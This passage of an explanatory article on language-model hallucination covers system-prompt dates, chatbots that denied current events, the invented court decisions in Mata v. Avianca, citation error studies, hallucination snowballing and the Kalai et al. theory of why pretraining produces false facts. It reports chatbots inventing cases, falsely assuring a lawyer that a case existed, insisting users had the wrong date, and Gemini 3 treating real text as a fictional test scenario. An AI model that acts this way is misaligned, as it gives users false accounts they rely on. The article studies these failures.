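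But adding a date does not update the rest of what the model has learned. Van Adrichem and colleagues put a current year in the system prompt of a small model they had trained to use such a line. Across 351 years, the model gave the right year 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses matched the new year only 1.7% of the time. The best of the larger models they tested matched tenses 53.3% of the time. In the Vietnamese test, a date after the reform reduced outdated answers in only four of the 16 models, three of them Claude models.

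The date in the system prompt can affect answers that have nothing to do with time. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) tested six models on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and following instructions, and changed only that date. Between two dates from 2024 to 2026, a median of 6.6% of the answers switched from right to wrong or the reverse. The switches mostly cancelled out, so overall accuracy moved by only about two percentage points, but a user may still see a model get a question right one day and wrong the next.

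### Chatbots that denied the present

In February 2023, days after Microsoft opened its new Bing chatbot to a limited group, a user asked where *Avatar* was showing. Willison recounts that Bing first took this to mean the 2009 film. When the user specified the sequel, *The Way of Water*, Bing said it was not out yet and would open on 16 December 2022. The user asked for the date, and Bing correctly gave 12 February 2023. According to Fortune (2023), it then said that December 2022 was in the future, said it was "very confident" that the year was 2022, and suggested that the user's phone was showing the wrong date.

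Bing had a search engine, and the correct date was in the conversation. It is unclear whether Bing searched before these replies, and a search could have returned an old page announcing the release. The exchange resembles the later finding by van Adrichem and colleagues that a model can state one year while its other associations fit an earlier one. Once Bing had written that the film was not out, that statement also became part of the text it was continuing, as in the invented complaint against Mark Walters.

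Gemini 3 did the same without access to search. Google gave the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy access a day before the model's release on 18 November 2025. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that its pretraining data ended in 2024. When Karpathy told it that the year was 2025, it replied that he was tricking it. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* reports that after he connected it to the internet, it accepted the date, apologised and wrote that it was suffering from "a massive case of temporal shock".

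*Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a case similar to Karpathy's. When the model was asked to edit non-fiction about recent events in AI, its visible reasoning included the conclusion that it had to treat the text as "a purely fictional scenario with 2025 as the date".

The third case involved a real news event, the US attack on Caracas on 3 January 2026 and the capture of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. A few hours later, the magazine Wired asked the free, default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, along with the AI search service Perplexity, why this had happened. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes part of the report. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen," and attributed the confusion to things such as sensational headlines and misinformation on social media. Marcus's *Why ChatGPT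 can’t be trusted with breaking news* notes that Perplexity also denied the capture, while Claude and Gemini got the news right.

Wired called the errors expected behaviour because models have cutoffs, and ChatGPT's was September 2024. The Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, disagreed in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). When its researchers asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, this time it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the researchers inferred that search had been available on 3 January but ChatGPT had not used it. Searching costs money and takes time, so chatbots do not search for every question, and software decides when they do.

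The additional news coverage available by 5 January could also have helped, but a lack of coverage does not explain ChatGPT's reply, because Claude and Google's chatbot had answered correctly on the morning of the attack. A spokesman for Perplexity, whose main product is search, told Wired that its system had flagged the question as likely fraud and so devoted fewer resources to it, which could have led to an answer based on old data.

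ChatGPT's flat denial was a separate error from its failure to search. As with the earthquakes in Turkey, it could have accurately replied that it had no information about the period. But users also ask questions with false premises, so developers have reason to train models to reject such premises. An old model can't use its training data to distinguish a surprising event after the cutoff from something a user made up.

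In an experiment with FreshQA, Vu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 search results along with each question, then tested the effect of also telling it to check whether the question's premise was valid. This instruction raised accuracy on questions with false premises from 36.3% to 59.7%, but lowered it on questions with valid premises from 62.5% to 27.1%. It lowered GPT-4's accuracy on questions with valid premises by only about three percentage points, so a better model can distinguish valid from false premises more reliably when it has the evidence. ChatGPT appears to have had no such evidence about Maduro, because it had not searched.

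### The cutoffs of current models

The ChatGPT model that denied Maduro's capture had training data about 15 months old, slightly older than the first ChatGPT's data at its launch. Some other models have later cutoffs. Anthropic says Claude Haiku 4.5's knowledge is reliable up to February 2025 and its training data ends in July 2025. A single cutoff date would not show that the five months in between are thinly covered. Official cutoffs for the newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, are hard to find.

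Developers who publish cutoffs define them differently, so the dates are hard to compare. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *FinCutBench*, therefore built a test of how recent a model's knowledge is. It contains 200 multiple-choice questions about financial news for each month from January 2023 to September 2026, and they plan to add a new set every month. For each model, they fit a line to accuracy that starts high, slopes downward and ends low. They report the months when the decline starts and ends, which vary from model to model.

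## The invented court decisions in Mata v. Avianca

In March 2023 a New York law firm filed a brief that relied on at least six court decisions invented by ChatGPT. The decisions were dated from 1999 to 2019, well before the model's cutoff, so newer training data would not have prevented the error. In *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023), federal judge P. Kevin Castel quoted the lawyer's requests to ChatGPT and compared the invented decisions with court records.

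### Requests that assumed the cases existed

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart hit his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim, arguing that Mata had missed the two-year deadline for suing under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused ("tolled") the time limit.

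Schwartz had practised for about 30 years, by his own account only in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases. He had heard of ChatGPT from relatives and the press, and testified that he "falsely assumed" it was "like a super search engine". A search engine returns only documents that exist, so anyone who thought ChatGPT was one would take a case name in its reply as evidence that the case was real.

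Schwartz first asked ChatGPT to "argue that the statute of limitations is tolled by bankruptcy of defendant" under the Convention. ChatGPT replied that the answer depended on the law of the country, then stated that a bankruptcy did toll the limitation period, but cited no cases. Schwartz then asked it to "provide case law in support", "show me specific holdings in federal cases" and "show me more cases". Castel wrote that the chatbot "complied by making them up".

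In the requests Castel quoted, Mata's lawyer never asked whether any court had ruled this way. He first asked for one side of an argument, and his later requests assumed that supporting cases existed. ChatGPT could have replied that it knew of none, and that may have been the right answer, since Avianca's lawyers wrote that Mata had cited no existing decision for his argument. But in the text the model was trained on, a request for case law is probably followed by case law far more often than by a refusal, and RLHF had then rewarded helpful answers.

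Schwartz wrote the brief from ChatGPT's excerpts, without the full text of any of the invented decisions. His colleague Peter LoDuca, who was admitted to practise in that court, signed it after checking only its style. Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court they could not find most of the cases. In April Castel ordered LoDuca to supply copies, and the two lawyers submitted more text from ChatGPT. Schwartz had already looked for one of the decisions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and failed to find it. He testified that he had thought it might be unpublished or hard to access, and that he "never thought it could be made up".

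Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case, and it replied that the case "does indeed exist" and that he could find it in Westlaw and LexisNexis, the main American legal databases. In May he presented this answer as an assurance that had misled him, but in June he said he had asked only after Castel threatened sanctions, when he already suspected the truth, and that the answer confirmed his suspicion. Because these accounts conflict, it is unclear whether the false assurance contributed to the filing. Castel treated the changing story as evidence of bad faith.

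Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000. He also made them write to Mata and to each judge ChatGPT had named as the author of an invented decision. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, and wrote that the record would have looked quite different if the lawyers had admitted the problem in March or April. They admitted it only on 25 May. The lawyers' own defence counsel accidentally listed three of the invented cases as authorities in a brief about the sanctions, then noticed and corrected the mistake.

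### What was real in the Varghese opinion

ChatGPT presented *Varghese* as a 2019 decision of the Eleventh Circuit, one of the federal appeals courts. Some of its details matched real records, but often those of other cases.

| Part of the opinion | ChatGPT's version | What Castel found |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | Jordan, Rosenbaum and Higginbotham | All real, but Higginbotham sits on the Fifth Circuit |
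| Docket number | 18-13694 | Belongs to *Cornea v. U.S. Attorney General* |
| Place in the law reports | 925 F.3d 1339 | Falls within *J.D. v. Azar*, a decision of another appeals court |
| Parties | Varghese and China Southern Airlines | The court had had no party named Varghese since at least 2010 |
| Subject | The Montreal Convention's time limit and the halt to lawsuits during a bankruptcy | Both exist, but the court issued no such decision |

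The story in the opinion changed partway through. At first, Susan Varghese was suing over the death of George Scaria Varghese. The plaintiff then became Anish Varghese, whom the airline had denied boarding on an overbooked flight from Bangkok. He filed for one kind of bankruptcy and later, without explanation, was in another. The text stopped without a conclusion, and Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". A careful reader could have noticed these faults in the excerpt, but not from the case name and citation alone.

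*Varghese* also cited other decisions, and Castel described his checks on twelve of them. Four did not exist, and two had the names of real cases but false citations. The other six had correct names and citations, but they did not contain the words ChatGPT quoted or did not support the point it cited them for. These six are the hardest to catch because a lawyer who looks up the citation finds a real case and has to read it to discover the error.

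The other invented decisions had similar faults. *Miller v. United Airlines* concerned a real crash in 1991, but it applied a treaty on international travel to a domestic flight and referred to a 1992 bankruptcy by the airline, of which Castel found no record. *Petersen v. Iran Air* confused the District of Columbia with the state of Washington and cited itself as a precedent.

### Why the form was right and the details wrong

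The citation "925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019)" means volume 925 of the Federal Reporter's third series, page 1339, decided by the Eleventh Circuit in 2019. Every citation to that series has the same format, so the pattern appears very many times in a model's training data. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist who collects court cases like Mata, said in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) that the fixed format gives an AI model an easy template for fakes.

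ChatGPT had learned which years went with which volumes of the law reports, as well as the citation format. For eight of the invented citations, Castel identified the real decision at that location and its year. ChatGPT had given the right year for all eight but the right court for only four. Publishers issue the volumes in order, so a citation to any decision in volume 925 helps a model learn that this volume goes with 2019. A model can learn which decision begins on a given page only from citations to that decision. Most decisions appear in few documents, and models tend not to retain facts that are rare in their training data.

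Two of the false citations show how a model can mix up pieces of real ones. The Supreme Court's decision in *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* is at 516 U.S. 217, but ChatGPT placed a case of that name at 516 F.3d 1237, which has the right volume number in the wrong series. It also moved *In re BDC 56* from volume 330 of the Federal Reporter to volume 330 of the Bankruptcy Reporter.

A citation is correct only if all its details are. If a model gives a case's name, volume, page, court and year, and has an independent 0.8 probability of getting each one right, the probability that all five are right is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. About two in three citations would therefore contain an error, even though four in five individual details would be correct.

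In practice the details are not independent, as the matching years and volumes show. A model may have learned a famous case thoroughly and an obscure one hardly at all. If it gets all five details right for 80% of cases and all five wrong for the rest, 80% of its citations are fully correct. If a different detail is wrong in each fifth of the citations, none are fully correct. Each detail is right 80% of the time in both cases, so that level of accuracy is compatible with any share of fully correct citations from 0 to 80%.

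Errors in academic references seem to cluster. Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, checked references from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When GPT-3.5 cited a work that existed, it got the authors wrong 14% of the time, the title 6% and the year 22%. For articles it also got the journal wrong 14% of the time, and for articles and chapters the volume, issue or page numbers 34%. If these errors were independent, about 36% of its references to real articles would have none of them. But 57% of its references to real works had no substantive errors, and this rate varied little between articles, books and other types.

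The numbers were wrong more often than the names and titles, which fits the explanation above. A model can partly reconstruct an article's title from its subject, but nothing about the subject suggests the page number. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* reports a similar pattern for the later model GPT-4o. Among GPT-4o's references to real works, 36% of the journal articles' DOIs (the codes that identify papers online) were wrong, compared with 15% of the author lists.

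The calculation also holds only if a right answer exists. *Varghese* had no correct page number, so more accurate data on page numbers would not have let a model fix the citation. The model would have had to leave the case out.

### How one false statement leads to others

When Schwartz asked for more cases, the conversation already contained several invented ones. ChatGPT continued from them, as it later continued from its false claims about Mark Walters.

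Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, tested whether an early error can make a model state things it would otherwise reject. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions, one set on each of these topics: whether a number was prime, whether a US senator from a given state had attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connected two cities. The models nearly always began with "yes" or "no", although answering correctly required several steps of work. GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 40% of the time and GPT-4 17%.

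After giving a wrong answer, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 invented a reason for it, which Zhang and colleagues call "hallucination snowballing". For example, GPT-4 wrongly said that 9677 was not prime, then justified this by claiming that 13 times 745 equals 9677, when the product is 9685. When the researchers asked about the factor in a new conversation, GPT-4 correctly said that 13 does not divide 9677. Overall, GPT-3.5 Turbo recognised 67% of its own false claims when it saw them separately, and GPT-4 recognised 87%.

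The experiment shows that a model can make a false claim even when it has the relevant knowledge. It does not show how common snowballing is in ordinary use, because the researchers chose questions likely to cause it. Every number in the first set was prime, and the right answer in the other two sets was always no, so a model that tended to choose the wrong word would do badly throughout.

Asking the models to think step by step greatly reduced wrong answers. They made no errors on the senator questions and got at most 10% of the prime number questions wrong. But when GPT-4 still answered wrongly, about 95% of those answers contained a snowballed claim, because an early mistake in the reasoning led to others. Raising the sampling temperature did not help.

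The false statement can also come from the user. According to *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025), a false premise in the prompt strengthens the model's association with a false answer, much as the model's own earlier errors do. Schwartz introduced such a premise whenever he assumed in a request that courts had accepted his argument.

Schwartz might not have exposed the invented cases by asking about them in a new conversation. Doing so worked in the experiment because the models could check a factor or a flight using knowledge they had or information in the prompt. A model has no comparable way to check whether an obscure case exists. Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) found in *Large Legal Fictions* that models tended to answer "yes" when asked whether a case was real, even if the researchers had made it up. The same tendency may explain why ChatGPT assured Schwartz that *Varghese* was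 real, whether or not the earlier conversation influenced its answer.

### How often models gave false answers about cases and references

Dahl and colleagues also measured how much models knew about American case law. They drew 5,000 cases from each of the three levels of the federal courts and asked four models without search about them. The questions ranged from which court had decided a case to whether two decisions agreed. They ran more than 800,000 queries. For questions with a known answer, they set the temperature to zero, so random choice of tokens does not explain the errors. They did not count a refusal to answer as an error, but refusals were rare.

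GPT-4 did best but still gave false answers 58% of the time. GPT-3.5 came second, followed by Google's PaLM 2 and then Meta's Llama 2, which gave false answers 88% of the time. On whether two Supreme Court decisions agreed, the models did about as well as a coin toss. They did better on Supreme Court cases than on lower-court cases, and much better on the most prominent tenth of Supreme Court cases than on the rest. A lawyer who asked mainly about famous cases would therefore have seen fewer errors than these averages suggest.

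The researchers had no answer key for some questions, such as what a case's central ruling was. They asked each of these questions twice at a temperature of 1 and used GPT-4 to detect contradictions between the two answers. A model can give the same false answer twice, so this method gives only a minimum error rate, which was 63% for central rulings.

One of their tests resembles Schwartz's requests. The researchers asked about dissents that judges had never written, and asked in which year a court had overruled decisions that were never overruled. The models often made up a dissent or a year. Llama 2 was the exception, but it often rejected the question by claiming that the real case or judge did not exist.

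These questions were about existing cases, whereas Schwartz asked ChatGPT to find cases for him. Walters and Wilder tested a task closer to his. In April 2023 they asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write short papers on 42 topics, such as the effects of Brexit and the purpose of Stonehenge, each with at least five scholarly references. They then searched for all 636 references in library databases, publishers' websites and elsewhere.

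| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| References checked | 222 | 414 |
| Invented works, all types | 55% | 18% |
| Invented journal articles | 73% | 18% |
| Invented books | 23% | 8% |
| Invented book chapters | 70% | 70% |
| Real works cited with a substantive error | 43% | 24% |

Only about a quarter of GPT-3.5's references were both real and free of substantive errors, compared with about 62% of GPT-4's. Nearly all the invented articles named a real journal, so checking that the journal existed would have caught almost none of them. The chapter figures are based on only 10 chapters from GPT-3.5 and 23 from GPT-4.

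The rate of 55% was not unusual for the period. Walters and Wilder combined the results of six earlier studies, most of them in medicine, and found that ChatGPT had invented 51% of 732 references. The rates in those studies ranged from 17% to 94%, depending heavily on the subject and the request. Only one of the 42 papers GPT-3.5 wrote included a note that its references were samples and not meant to represent actual sources.

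Newer models invent far fewer references. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* reports that the default version of ChatGPT-5 invented 195 of 2,736 references (7%) when asked about orthopaedic surgery guidelines. Even so, fewer than half of its references were correct in all seven details the researchers checked. If errors were independent, 90% accuracy on each detail would leave only about 48% of references fully correct.

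The problem has shrunk further since then. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* summarises a *Nature* report on a test of 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. The researchers repeated prompts that had exposed faults in earlier models, and the newest models almost never cited nonexistent academic works. Maxim Topaz, a medical AI researcher at Columbia University, noted that scientific papers nevertheless contain more invented references than in 2023. He thought this was probably because more people use language models, including some older ones.

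### What the count of court cases can show

Soon after the *Mata* story broke, Simon Willison predicted that it would deter many lawyers from making the same mistake. Willison (2025) called this assumption naive in a post about a database of such cases, which Charlotin, who teaches at two French universities, had started in April 2025. The database includes an entry earlier than *Mata*, from May 2023, when an Australian court noted fictitious authorities in a self-represented man's appeal.

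Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, along with some in which AI use was only alleged. It listed 1,455 by 17 May 2026. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, reported 2,184 on 10 October, and *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gave a total of 2,334 on 23 November.

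Of the 1,492 American entries in October, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Vaquill found that Charlotin had marked only 116 of the lawyers' cases as leading to a professional sanction, and others ended in a warning. The AI tool is not identified in most of the lawyers' cases. ChatGPT is the most common of those identified, but some are research tools sold to lawyers. These research tools retrieve real documents before answering, yet they still gave false answers 17% to 33% of the time in a test cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

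Charlotin's total is cumulative, so it can't fall. It also can't be converted into an error rate, because nobody knows how many court filings people prepared with AI. If people used AI for ten times as many filings and the share containing invented cases halved, the count would still rise fivefold. It would also rise if judges and opposing lawyers checked citations more often.

Many cases never reach the database. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) points out that courts miss some invented citations and do not mention others in their decisions. Most American decisions also come from state trial courts, which rarely publish them where Charlotin could easily find them. The total also depends on what counts as a case. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached 100 British cases in October by including suspected ones.

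The count does show that the mistake has persisted, and individual decisions show how. The Straits Times describes a Louisiana lawyer whose clerk found invented quotations in a draft written with Claude. Like Schwartz, the lawyer relied on a chatbot to check its own work. He asked Claude to correct the quotations and filed the result without reading it. In May 2026 the judge found seven quotations that were invented or misrepresented, and fined the lawyer $1,000.

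The number of new cases per quarter shows the trend better than the total. Robert reports that it fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, and he does not think there are many cases overall. His explanation fits the lower rates of invented references in newer models. But part of the decline may disappear as he finds and adds older decisions. The total rose by 150 between 10 October and 23 November, but Robert gives only 117 cases for the fourth quarter so far, so the figures for earlier quarters were probably still growing.

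## A stranger's birthday: why training on text produces false facts

In May 2025, researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese open-weight model, for the birthday of one of them, Adam Tauman Kalai, who studies machine learning at OpenAI. They told it to reply with a day and month only if it knew. In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in the autumn. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) opens with this test and gives a mathematical explanation of such errors.

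They also asked three chatbots, without web search, for the title of Kalai's dissertation. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Meta's Llama each gave a different title and year, all of them wrong. Only ChatGPT named the right university, Carnegie Mellon. Like the invented decisions in *Mata*, the answers had the right form and an occasional correct detail.

Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining leads to such errors even if every sentence in the training data is true. They also argue that most tests of language models reward guessing, which helps the errors survive later training.

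### Patterns and arbitrary facts

Large models rarely misspell words or leave a bracket unclosed. Millions of documents follow the same rules of spelling and punctuation, so a model can learn those rules and apply them to sentences it has never seen. Birthdays follow no such rules. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, illustrates the difference with photos of pets. Software can learn to tell cats from dogs if it has enough labelled photos. If each label gave the pet's birthday instead, the software would always make mistakes, because nothing in a photo indicates the date.

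Many facts are only partly predictable. In the *Mata* citations, ChatGPT could predict a decision's year from the volume number, but its starting page is nearly as arbitrary as a birthday.

Some errors have a different cause, and a better model can fix them. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three in each of ten trials. The right answer is one, which can be worked out from the question, but the model receives the word as a few tokens, such as "EEP" and "SEE", rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly. Reasoning could not have produced Kalai's birthday, because a question about it doesn't contain the information needed to work it out.

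### From judging answers to generating them

To generate only valid answers, a model has to avoid all the invalid ones, so generating is at least as hard as judging whether a given answer is valid. Kalai and colleagues express this as a formula.

They divide all plausible answers into valid ones, V, and errors, E, and imagine a test called Is-It-Valid that presents answers one at a time. Half of the answers come from the training text, which the proof assumes to be free of errors. The other half are errors, picked at random with equal chances. Any language model can take this test. If it gives an answer a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, that counts as a verdict of "valid". Anything else counts as "invalid". For every base model,

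err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that the model generates an error.
- err_iiv is the share of the Is-It-Valid test that the model gets wrong.
- |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid answers and errors.
- δ (delta) measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to answers above the threshold and the share of the training text that those answers make up.

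Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. One date is valid and 364 are errors, so the threshold is 1/364. Each date has a probability of 1/365, which is below the threshold, so the model classifies every date as invalid. This is wrong only for the true date, which makes up half of the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. δ is zero because no answer lies above the threshold. The formula gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%. If the model names a date at random, it will be wrong 364 times in 365, which is also 99.73%.

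The proof treats answers above and below the threshold separately. Each false answer above it has a probability of more than 1/|E| in the model's output but makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so these errors are at least twice as common in the output as in the test. Below the threshold, the model's mistakes on the test are true statements to which it assigns a low probability. Suppose these make up 30% of the training text, and therefore 15% of the test. If the model is well calibrated, about 30% of its output also falls below the threshold. Each valid answer there has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they account for at most |V|/|E|, and the rest of that 30% must be errors.

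### Why pretraining keeps δ small

A model can avoid errors if δ is large. For example, a model that answers every question about a birthday with "I don't know" never gives a false date. But if those questions are followed by dates in the training text, its δ is 1, the highest possible value, and it predicts the training text very badly.

Pretraining works against this because it adjusts the model to reduce the average loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that came next. Suppose the answers above the threshold make up 30% of the model's output but 40% of the training text. Raising all their probabilities by the same small factor, and lowering the others to keep the total at 100%, would reduce the loss. Kalai and colleagues show that the loss initially changes at a rate of exactly δ, here 0.1, as that factor moves away from 1. While δ is above zero, a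 rescaling of this kind can still reduce the loss, and training will usually make that improvement if the model is flexible enough.

A low δ does not require much knowledge. A weather forecaster who gives the average chance of rain every day is calibrated in this sense, though the forecasts are of little use. In OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, the base model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, which supports the argument. The match was worse after RLHF.

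### Facts that appear only once

The formula depends on how often a model faces questions whose answers were missing from its training data. Nobody can count missing facts directly, but the mathematician Alan Turing devised a way to estimate them from how many things have been seen only once. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds and 20 are of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird will be of a new species is about 20%.

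Kalai and colleagues apply this to facts. Their singleton rate, sr, is the share of training examples that are the only mention of a fact. For facts with no pattern, they prove that the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, and |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question, which is 364 for a birthday. The 2 is the number of valid answers, which are the true date and "I don't know". The term with N allows for the role of chance in determining which facts reach the training data.

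Suppose the training data contains 100 million mentions of birthdays, and 20 million of these are the only mention of a particular person's birthday. The singleton rate is then 20%. The table compares this with a dataset that has the same rate but only 1,000 mentions.

| | 100 million mentions | 1,000 mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Singleton rate | 20% | 20% |
| Correction 2/364 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Correction for chance | 1.5% | 242% |
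| Minimum error rate, before subtracting δ | 18.0% | −222% |

With the larger dataset, a well-calibrated base model must give a false date in at least about 18% of cases. With the smaller one, which has 1,000 mentions, the formula gives a minimum below zero, which is uninformative because no error rate can be negative. A model trained on the smaller dataset may still make many errors, but the theorem doesn't prove that it must. At a singleton rate of 20%, the minimum is above zero only with at least about 330,000 mentions.

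Kalai and colleagues also describe a program that memorises every birthday in the data and picks random dates for everyone else. It is perfectly calibrated, and in the larger example its error rate is at most about 20.1%, close to the theoretical minimum. All its errors concern people whose birthdays are missing from the data, so the errors need not concern the 20 million people whose birthdays appear once. The number of people mentioned once only indicates how many others are likely to be missing.

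The singleton rate is also a share of mentions, not of people. If the other 80 million mentions covered four million people with 20 mentions each, 83% of the people in the data would appear only once, but the singleton rate would still be 20%. The error rate is likewise weighted by how often each question comes up, so someone who asks mainly about obscure people should expect more errors than the theorem's minimum.

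The theorem assumes that answers are random and unrelated to one another, that the training data contains no errors, that each fact can be written only one way, and that people's questions follow the same distribution as those in the training data. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when the data contains mistakes or a fact has several wordings. When answers aren't random, a model may make fewer errors than the theorem requires for arbitrary facts. For example, a model can guess birthplaces better than birthdays because a name may suggest where someone was born.

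### Tests on rare facts

Experiments had already linked errors to how rarely facts appear in training data. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) studied models whose training data was public. For each trivia question, they used software to count the training documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

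The count is rough, because only 33% of the 300 documents the researchers read contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained some of it. But the link was strong in every model they tested. They also checked whether questions about rare facts were simply harder. People who had the relevant text in front of them did best on those questions, so difficulty does not explain the models' results.

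To test for cause and effect, Kandpal and colleagues trained a smaller model twice, the second time after deleting every document relevant to a chosen set of trivia questions, about 30% of the training data. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had many relevant documents in the original data, but changed little on those with few, because the first version had already done badly on them.

Accuracy on rare facts improved slowly as models grew. Extending the trend, Kandpal and colleagues estimated that good accuracy would take roughly a quadrillion parameters, more than 5,000 times as many as BLOOM had, though such a long extrapolation is uncertain. Adding more web text would not help much either, because the collections they compared tended to cover the same facts poorly.

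The theorem is about facts that appear exactly once, and Miao and Kearns (2025) varied the share of such facts in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They trained very simple models, which choose each item based only on the one before it, on 10,000 facts about films, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of facts that appeared once (the singleton rate) rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false facts in the output rose from about 0% to about 50%. This increase fits the theorem, though the error rate was only about half the singleton rate. The theorem allows this gap if calibration is poor, and Miao and Kearns found that calibration got worse as the singleton rate rose.

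They then tested whether making a model less calibrated would reduce its false statements. They fine-tuned T5-Small, a small language model, on invented biographies and repeated 5% of the examples ten times late in training. This made the model overconfident about the repeated facts. False statements fell by roughly 40%, while accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. This supports the theory's claim that calibration and fabrication are connected.

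It is less clear that this would help a chatbot. In two versions of GPT-2, an ancestor of GPT-3.5, repeating examples early in training reduced false statements by only 8–10%, and repeating them late increased false statements. A model may also bring up the repeated facts unprompted. The work is also not entirely independent of the theory. The published version lists its reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, which matches the initials and employers of Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, who proved the first version of the theorem in 2024.

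### The dispute over whether fabrication is inevitable

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argue in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that no language model can ever be free of fabrications, and they offer a proof that does not depend on rare facts. They define a hallucination as any difference between a model's output and the correct output, and assume that every question has exactly one correct output.

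Their proof uses a method called diagonalisation. Suppose all possible models are in one list and all possible questions are in another, and the first model answers "yes" to the first question, the second model "no" to the second, and the third "yes" to the third. If the correct answers are defined as "no", "yes" and "no", and so on down both lists, every model is wrong at least once. To make each model wrong infinitely often, Xu and colleagues define the correct answer to each question so that it differs from the answers of all the models up to that point in the list. The hundredth model is then wrong about the hundredth question and every later one.

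Xu and colleagues prove their result by constructing correct answers that the models get wrong. The proof shows that every model would be wrong about some possible set of truths, but not that the truth about birthdays or court decisions is such a set, or that errors are common. They acknowledge that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their theorem about individual models does not cover models that receive outside knowledge, for example from a search engine. Their result is more clearly relevant in practice to problems that take too much computation, such as listing every possible string of a given length.

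In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept the proof but dispute its importance. An infinite set of questions can still have a tiny probability of being asked. Suppose half of the questions people ask are one character long, a quarter are two characters long, and so on. Infinitely many possible questions are longer than 20 characters, but only about one in a million questions asked would be that long. Suzuki and colleagues prove that, with enough good training data and a suitable algorithm, developers can make the probability of a hallucination as low as they like. They conclude that when fabrications are common in practice, the cause is the data or the algorithm.

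This is compatible with the birthday theorem. For arbitrary facts, "enough" data would have to include nearly every fact people ask about, and the singleton rate would then be close to zero. Real training data falls far short of that for obscure people.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) gives another argument for inevitability, which is that a model of limited size can't store an unlimited number of unrelated facts. Storage is limited, but a missing fact leads to a false statement only if the model answers anyway.

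Kalai and colleagues make the same point in reply to claims that such errors are inevitable. They describe a program that answers a fixed set of questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, does calculations with a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. The program never fabricates anything, and it is badly calibrated as a model of ordinary text, as their formula requires. In their view, errors are inevitable only for base models trained to match the distribution of text, and later training can move a model away from that distribution.

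The two sides disagree partly about what counts as a hallucination. Xu and colleagues' formal definition includes "I don't know" whenever a correct answer exists, whereas Kalai and colleagues treat it as a valid response. The reply refutes the claim that every model must make false statements. But a program limited to fixed questions can't replace a chatbot, which has to judge for each new question whether to answer. The practical issue for a developer, which OpenAI faced with ChatGPT in 2022, is how many correct answers a model has to give up to avoid a given number of false ones.

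### Tests that reward guessing

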